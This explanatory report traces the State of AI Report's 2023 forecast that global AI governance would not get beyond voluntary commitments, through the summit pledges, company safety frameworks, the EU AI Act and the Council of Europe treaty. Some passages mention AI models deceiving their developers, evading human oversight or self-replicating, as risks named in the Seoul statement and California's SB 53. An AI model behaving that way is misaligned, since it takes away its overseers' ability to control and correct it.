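# The State of AI Report's 2023 forecast that global AI governance would not get beyond voluntary commitments

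## What the report predicted in October 2023, and why

The State of AI Report is a long annual slide deck reviewing artificial intelligence. Nathan Benaich, general partner of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published it since 2018, for several of those years with another investor, Ian Hogarth. The TIME article *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (Perrigo, 2023) called it a popular bellwether for the industry. Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months. A year later, the authors publicly grade their own forecasts as hits, partials or misses, with a one-line reason for each grade. A partial is a forecast that got the direction right but failed some specific condition. The State of AI Report (2026) predictions page lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts graded so far.

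The sixth edition of the *State of AI Report* (Benaich, 2023), published on 12 October 2023, listed ten forecasts on slide 157. The seventh was: "We see limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments." The forecast window ran until 10 October 2024, when the next edition came out and graded the forecast YES.

Several of the report's other forecasts named a specific event that could be checked, such as a training run costing more than $1 billion, an investigation by one of two named competition regulators, or a song in the top ten of a chart. The only definite part of the governance forecast was its deadline. The State of AI Report did not define "limited" or "global", or give an example of an agreement that would have proved the forecast wrong.

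The wording of the 2023 forecast leaves room for some progress. *State of AI Report 2024* is harsher and says that "global governance efforts stall" (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024, slide 8), which a small step forward would contradict.

Perrigo's article, which went online the evening before the launch, listed a forecast that problems with enforcement and interpretation would keep the EU's AI Act from being widely adopted as a model for other countries. That forecast is not on slide 157. Perrigo had probably seen an earlier draft. If so, the State of AI Report dropped a second pessimistic forecast about governance before publication.

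### What counts as binding

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that no court or regulator can enforce. A binding instrument is a treaty or law that creates legal duties for those who join it or fall under it. Under the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty is a written agreement, governed by international law, in which states or international organisations with the power to make treaties intend to create legal rights and duties. A document's title does not settle whether it is binding. Governments often choose the word "declaration" because they want to state aspirations without taking on duties, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China is a treaty.

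Treaties acquire legal force in steps. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording, and states then sign it. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature expresses only a willingness to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, though a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to the treaty's duties when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has approved the text and passed any necessary domestic laws. The last step is entry into force, which South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation defines as the moment when the treaty becomes legally binding on its parties. Many treaties require a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force, so a treaty can have many signatories while its main obligations bind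 no state.

UN General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations that do not bind even the states that voted for them, except on the UN's internal business, such as its budget. The Assembly can adopt the text of a treaty by resolution, as it did in 1989 with the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but the treaty's duties apply only to states that join it. According to the United Nations guide, some non-binding declarations, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, may later become binding as customary law, meaning rules that states come to follow as a matter of obligation. That process is too slow to matter much for a forecast with a twelve-month deadline.

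### The reasons in the politics slides

The State of AI Report gives no reasons next to the forecast. A reader has to reconstruct them from the politics section of the deck, mainly slides 122 to 129, and from what Benaich published elsewhere on the same day.

The section begins with national rules, which differed widely. Britain and India held that existing law could cover the risks for now, although both governments had begun to hedge. The EU was in the closing stages of its AI Act, with special duties for every commercial provider of a foundation model, the type of large, general-purpose model behind products such as ChatGPT. China already required developers to register their algorithms with the government, and it imposed labelling and censorship requirements. The report described a US federal law as unlikely soon. American states were legislating piecemeal, and Canada was attempting a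 slimmer version of the EU's act. Benaich asked on slide 122 whether the world had reached "peak" divergence, since countries were settling into a handful of camps. That could make negotiation easier, because everyone knows where the others stand, or harder, because each camp now has its own system to defend. Benaich (2023) took the gloomier view in the launch post, *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023*, writing of "a lack of concrete progress towards global governance" while governments pursued conflicting approaches.

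Slide 126 covers international institutions. People who wanted a world body for AI tended to model it on one of three precedents: the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments; and CERN, a physics laboratory that many countries fund together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), for example, outlines a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the climate panel. Its experts would assess matters such as the dual-use capabilities of advanced systems and the effect of regulation on innovation, so that governments could start from agreed evidence. A later literature review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), cites such proposals from 2023 onwards, several of which combine functions from different precedents.

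Benaich wrote that these ideas "remain confined to academic papers for the moment". That was a slight overstatement, because the next slide reported that OpenAI had argued for an eventual AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Mustafa Suleyman of the AI company Inflection had outlined a three-tier global structure with Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group. But the report named no government that had taken up any of these plans, and government support was what mattered for a forecast about the next twelve months.

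Governments had begun more modest efforts. The EU and the US were drafting a joint code of conduct, which would include standards on risk audits and transparency. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, was setting up a "Hiroshima AI process" to find a collective approach to generative AI. In August the UN had opened a consultation to prepare recommendations for its 2024 Summit of the Future. Britain was planning a summit on AI safety for November 2023, with China among the guests. The EU–US code was non-binding by design, and the State of AI Report described none of the other efforts as a route to a treaty.

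The report's politics slides do not mention the AI treaty that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, was already negotiating. The treaty may have seemed too regional to count as global governance, or the negotiations may have gone unnoticed.

Companies were moving faster than states. Slide 127 describes the largest laboratories as trying to "fill the vacuum". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote responsible development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and share knowledge with policymakers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spent May and June touring capitals, proposing independent audits and the licensing of powerful models. Anthropic favoured a mix of legislation, outside auditing and internal controls. Some of these proposals would have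 needed binding law, which companies can lobby for but not enact, so their early efforts were likely to produce voluntary commitments first.

The last reason was the dispute over chips. In late 2022 the US had barred the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese firms. The State of AI Report interpreted this as a shift from merely slowing Chinese technology to trying to degrade it. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own exports. China barred operators of its infrastructure from using chips made by the American company Micron, required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and blocked Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of the chip manufacturer Tower Semiconductor. It also suggested linking access to semiconductors to progress on climate pledges, which the US immediately rejected. Benaich wrote in the launch post that many of the proposed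 governance models need "long-standing geopolitical rivals, currently locked in the chip wars", to cooperate.

This is a good argument against a world agency with inspectors, which would achieve little without both the US and China. It is much weaker against a treaty among governments that already agree with one another. Such a treaty would also go beyond voluntary commitments, and the forecast includes no rule for deciding whether it would be "global".

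### The White House pledges of July 2023

On slide 125, the State of AI Report uses the phrase "voluntary commitment" for an agreement that the White House reached in July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That agreement is the most likely model for the phrase in the forecast.

The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight pledges. The companies would:

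- test their models before release by having insiders and outside experts attack them (red-teaming), looking for help with weapons or hacking, for instance, or an ability to self-replicate;
- work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
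- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The same document showed the pledges' limits. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, which excluded GPT-4, the leading model at the time. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In his speech on 21 July, President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Benaich, however, noted that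 some of the pledges involved third-party evaluation without specifying the third party, and that a company could in theory ignore the findings.

Companies made these promises to the US government, which also intended them to support international work on AI governance. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September 2023. The White House fact sheet for that round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists twenty governments that American officials had consulted, including Japan, Britain, Kenya and Brazil but not China. It presents the pledges as a complement to the G7 process and the British summit.

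Apple joined in July 2024, so sixteen companies had signed by the end of the forecast window on 10 October 2024. The White House had still created no mechanism to monitor whether they kept their commitments. A systematic check came only in August 2025, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, because the companies had not promised to publish proof except under the pledge on public reporting, and there are reasonable security reasons not to reveal how model weights are protected. But without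 disclosure, outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its promises. Wang and colleagues also note that the pledges were not undone when President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded.

### An earlier forecast that failed

The State of AI Report may also have been cautious because an earlier forecast about regulation had failed, though this is an inference and the report does not give it as a reason. The 2022 edition predicted on slide 108 that an elected politician in the UK, the US or the EU would back a proposal to regulate "AGI Labs like Biosafety Labs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people across the full range of valuable work. Biosafety laboratories handle dangerous microbes under rules that grow stricter with the danger. One politician's support would have been enough for the forecast to come true. A year later the report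 graded it a miss, noting that calls for regulation had grown but that nobody had yet backed this idea.

That forecast was one of the misses in a year when five out of nine came true, by the count in Benaich's letter to readers, Air Street Press (2023). A similar forecast from 2019, that at least one major AI company would substantially change its own governance, had also failed. The full scorecard, on the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* page, gives the verdict as "Nope, business as usual." After wrongly predicting change twice, the authors had some reason to predict very little of it in 2023, though the evidence in the politics slides would have been reason enough on its own.

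Hogarth, who co-authored the 2022 edition, took no part in writing the 2023 one. He had left to chair the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million for work on the safety of the most capable models. Benaich disclosed the move on slide 123 and in the launch post. The same government was about to host the November summit, which Benaich did not dismiss. Air Street Press wrote in the letter that the summit "may help start to crystallize some of this thinking".

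## The AI safety summits and the companies' pledges, from Bletchley to 2026

The G7 made the first international agreement on AI in the forecast period. On 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit opened, its leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (G7, 2023) called on developers to commit to the code. The principles and the code came out of the Hiroshima AI process, which the State of AI Report had described as under way.

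The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for developers. Many resemble the White House pledges of July 2023, but the code also includes contributing to international technical standards and protecting personal data and intellectual property. The G7 governments called the code "voluntary guidance" for developers to follow while governments worked out more lasting rules, and left each jurisdiction free to apply it in its own way. They set no deadline or sanctions, and promised only to develop proposals for monitoring.

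The monitoring tool arrived in February 2025, after the forecast window had closed. It is a voluntary questionnaire on seven areas of safety practice, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filled in the questionnaire by June 2026, but Meta, xAI and Mistral, which also have their headquarters in G7 countries, had not.

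### The governments' texts at Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) at the British summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response, and support an international research network. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The only dated commitment was to meet again in 2024, and the declaration has no provision for monitoring or sanctions.

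The list of countries was more impressive than the promises. The United States and China both joined. Benaich had given their rivalry as a reason to expect little, but it evidently did not prevent a common statement of concern, at least one that required nothing of either country. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, thirteen days after the forecast's window closed.

Four leading developers also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given pre-release access to Britain's AI Safety Institute, the successor to Hogarth's taskforce. Computer Weekly repeated this a month later in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) and asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments. Officials answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

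South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government texts, reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which called for cooperation on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity and for national rules that work together. In an annex, they also stated their ambition to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, in an international network. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China signed none of the three texts, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes in its account of British AI policy that the country did not rule out taking part in later summits.

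The ministers' statement is the most concrete of the three. It describes two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. No government text from the summits came closer to setting a deadline, and this one applied only to proposals. The governments that met in France nine months later adopted no common thresholds.

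### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies went further than the governments at Seoul, where sixteen of them agreed on the first day to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

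The central promise was to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the time of the French summit. According to the full text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models come;
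3. explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within those thresholds;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below it.

The fourth step ends with the strongest commitment in any text from the summits, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, to be open about how they carry it out unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and to explain outsiders' role in checking them.

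The commitments are more specific than "high-level" suggests. They have named signatories, a deadline for a document whose existence can be checked, and a rule for when to stop. They also specify that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The White House pledges of the year before had no stopping rule and no deadline for a comparable document.

The commitments are still unenforceable, since they are voluntary by their own terms and provide for no inspector or penalty. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Several supporters quoted in the British government's announcement treated the commitments as groundwork for law. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was leading an international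 scientific report on AI safety for the summits, said regulation would obviously have to accompany the commitments.

The main promise was not yet due when the forecast window closed on 10 October 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before Seoul, so for them the commitments mostly confirmed existing policy. Until the French summit opened four months later, in February 2025, nobody could know whether the other signatories would follow.

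### Who published a framework, and how good the frameworks are

Many companies missed the deadline or met it only in part. On 19 February 2025, a week after the French summit, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) said that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them.

The fullest list of published policies is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. By late 2025, it included frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Ten of these were among the original sixteen, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed later. Six signatories had published nothing: the three Chinese companies (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published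 a framework for AI that runs on devices. These two cases explain why *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters while other studies count six.

The number of safety frameworks seems to have stopped growing early. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a proposal for outside audits, counted twelve as of May 2025. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, by then called Z.ai.

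A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and two other researchers checked every score for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

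Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. G42 came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as the study discloses. The criteria are deliberately demanding, because the other industries have had decades to develop their methods, so the low scores alone prove little. But a company that adopted the best provisions already in use among the twelve would score 54%, so the companies could have promised much more without inventing anything new.

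The Seoul text called for thresholds whose breach could be assessed, but every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. Most of the frameworks also leave pausing development to the company's discretion. The median score was 6% on safeguards against loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, and companies can do better or worse than they write. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's properties and test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Without independent audits, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had made some commitment to such audits, but Anthropic's covered only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether those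 procedures kept people safe.

The Future of Life Institute used a broader method for its 2026 index, collecting evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. For safety frameworks, seven outside experts gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Signing at Seoul seems to have made little difference to the grades of companies without a framework. Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F, though only Mistral had signed, and Z.ai and Alibaba both received a D−, though only Z.ai had signed.

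### The promise to stop

The commitment not to develop or deploy has fared worst. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some now make the decision depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's third framework, for example, lets the company justify a deployment partly on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

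The Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do. A company could reply that it still refuses to cross its thresholds and has merely redrawn them, which the text permits because each signatory defines its own limits. Companies must, however, give public reasons for any change. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its revision at length, but found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their commitments without clear justification. xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had removed numbers. One threshold for automated AI research had referred to progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, and the new version mentions only "historical rates".

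Companies have reasonable grounds for attaching conditions, since one that stops alone may lose ground to a less careful company without making the world safer. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but neither offered to go first. Both would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. A promise that companies had made individually in 2024 then depended on international coordination that did not exist.

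### Paris and New Delhi

The third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was named the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. Its final statement dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI and created no legal duties. China signed this time. The United States and Britain, which had both signed at Bletchley and Seoul, declined. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The summit was also the deadline for safety frameworks, so the American government was arguing against the kind of rules that might have enforced them just as they came due.

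India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States, Britain, China and dozens of other countries endorsed its declaration. It won such broad support by again relying on voluntary cooperation, so four summits in a little over two years had produced no binding instrument.

### Binding rules in single jurisdictions

The binding rules that appeared during the forecast window came from individual jurisdictions. On 30 October 2023, the day the G7 leaders endorsed their code, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Among other things, it used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order was still in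 force on 10 October 2024. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The EU's AI Act has lasted longer. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, ten weeks before the window closed, but its duties apply in stages and none of the main ones had begun by 10 October. The duties for providers of general-purpose models started in August 2025. Providers whose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties apply to them either way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed, xAI has accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused. Mistral never published the framework it had promised at Seoul, but by signing the code it accepted a similar obligation, and a regulator can now ask for the document.

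Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). But an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

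Two American states have turned parts of the companies' pledges into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, but California law now requires it to do so.

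New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident but generally allows only 72 hours to report one. As of December 2026, the act is not yet in effect. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These state laws cover publishing and reporting, but not the Seoul promise to withhold a model that cannot be made safe. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives the framework some legal weight. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines also give companies a reason to write cautiously, since a statement that the company "may consider" a pause is very hard to violate.

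## The Council of Europe treaty and the UN resolutions, from 2024 to 2026

Governments also produced a treaty on AI during the forecast window. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. States could sign it from 5 September, five weeks before the State of AI Report graded its forecast. The Council of Europe calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

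Work on the treaty had begun in 2019 with a committee that studied its feasibility. A second committee took over in 2022 to write it, so drafting was well under way when the State of AI Report left the treaty out of its politics slides. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), an official commentary on the text, the ministers opened the talks to interested states that shared the organisation's values and aims. The EU and eleven non-member states joined the negotiations, but China did not. The eleven were the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See.

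### What the treaty requires

The treaty places duties on states, not directly on companies (Council of Europe, 2024). A state that joins must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. The drafters wanted states to apply their existing obligations to AI and did not intend to create new human rights.

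Seven principles guide these measures: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters kept the principles general on purpose, and the more definite duties come in later chapters. Suppose a public office uses an AI system to help decide who receives welfare benefits, and the system could significantly affect people's rights. The government would need measures to ensure that:

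- the office documents the relevant information about the system and, where appropriate, gives it to the people affected;
- this information is sufficient for them to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed;
- they can complain to a competent authority.

The government would also need a process for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems. The process must consider how severe and how likely the harm is, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, it must require tests before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party must assess for itself whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

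The treaty's duties vary in strength. Parties must ensure that people have procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects their human rights, but need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. They need only take measures on reliability "as appropriate".

Enforcement is mostly domestic. Each party must set up or name at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Parties must also report on their measures to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but the treaty provides for no court or fines. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

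Parties also have a wide choice of ways to comply. A government may conclude that its existing laws are sufficient. The commentary also accepts measures that are not legally binding, and mentions industry agreements that support self-regulation. A state could therefore meet a binding obligation partly through voluntary commitments, which blurs the forecast's distinction between the two.

### Security, defence and research

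The treaty does not cover national defence, which is also outside the Council of Europe's statute. Parties do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The security exception depends on an activity's purpose rather than the technology involved, so the treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

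The exclusion for research matters more for frontier AI. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a new model would therefore often be outside the treaty until release. Once the model is available, its design and development should in principle also comply. The companies' Seoul commitments apply even before release. The treaty does not single out the most capable models or set a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

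### How each party deals with private companies

Parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as contractors. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare how it will do this when it signs or ratifies, and may change its declaration at any time.

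The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces the declarations made by October 2026. There were three:

- Norway declared on signing, in a single sentence, that it would apply the main chapters to private actors. If Norway ratifies, a bank that uses AI to judge creditworthiness will come under the same principles as a public agency.
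- The EU made the same choice when it ratified in May 2026, but named the AI Act as the means. For companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, the declaration probably changes little, because the act already applies to them.
- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025, and did not specify any.

According to the commentary, the duty to address private-sector risks binds every party, but a party can fulfil it without new legislation, including through "administrative and voluntary measures". One state could therefore comply by imposing legal duties on its companies, and another by relying on a voluntary code. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, signed without declaring its choice and would not have to declare it until it ratified.

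This flexibility drew criticism from within the organisation. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Legal scholar Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links how the treaty covers the two groups to its negotiation inside the Council of Europe. The drafters expected states that did not apply the main chapters to companies to develop their approach over time.

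### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. After a three-month wait, it enters into force on the first day of the following month.

Ten parties signed the treaty at a ministerial conference in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (De La Feld, 2024, *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*). Seven were member states of the Council of Europe: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom. The other three were Israel, the United States and the EU. No one else signed before 10 October, and no one had ratified the treaty by then. The signatories therefore had only the limited duty of good faith that comes with signature.

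The treaty could not have entered into force during the forecast window. Even if five governments had ratified it on the day it opened for signature, the three-month waiting period would have ended on 5 December 2024 and the duties would have begun on 1 January 2025.

Ratification has been slow since then. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, including new ones such as Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the treaty on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list from its treaty office. The Council of Europe had listed no further step on the treaty by 26 November.

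| | 10 October 2024 | 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 10 | 21 |
| Ratifications (five needed) | 0 | 2 |
| Ratifications by member states (three needed) | 0 | 1 |
| In force | No | No |

The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. The treaty needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. If all three arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

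None of the EU's 27 countries, which make up more than half of the Council of Europe's membership, has signed in its own name. As long as they leave the treaty to the EU, at least two of the three missing ratifications have to come from the other 19 members. The third could come from an outside signatory such as Canada or Japan. Fifteen of the 19 had signed by October 2026, but too few had approved the treaty domestically.

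Some secondary sources wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The Dutch database shows that, more than a year later, the United Kingdom and Norway had signed but not ratified the treaty, and France had not signed it.

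The treaty's preamble refers to a "globally applicable legal framework", but only the Council of Europe's member states, the EU and the eleven outside states that helped to draft it may sign. Any other country has to wait until the treaty is in force, and then needs an invitation to which all the parties consent. China, India and every African country therefore cannot join yet.

### The General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024

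The UN's resolutions had much wider support than the Council of Europe treaty but placed much lighter demands on countries. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution led by the United States. It passed without a vote, according to the official record, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). According to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, the resolution was non-binding, had more than 120 co-sponsoring countries, and was the Assembly's first global resolution on AI.

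According to the United Nations' summary of the resolution, member states resolved to narrow the gaps in access to AI within and between countries, and to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that would speed up progress towards the UN's 2030 development goals. The Assembly also encouraged governments and others to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks", as quoted in IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. Governments with approaches as different as those of the EU and India could agree to that without changing their policies.

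The UN General Assembly adopted a second resolution, led by China, on 1 July 2024. It passed unanimously with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about helping developing countries acquire the infrastructure, skills and institutions they need to use AI. It covers only non-military AI.

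The Assembly encouraged richer countries to share knowledge, train people, set up joint research laboratories and transfer technology, but only on "mutually agreed terms", which leaves any government free to refuse. It also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China may have had American export controls on chips in mind, but the resolution doesn't mention chips or name any country, and the United States could accept it without lifting any of the controls.

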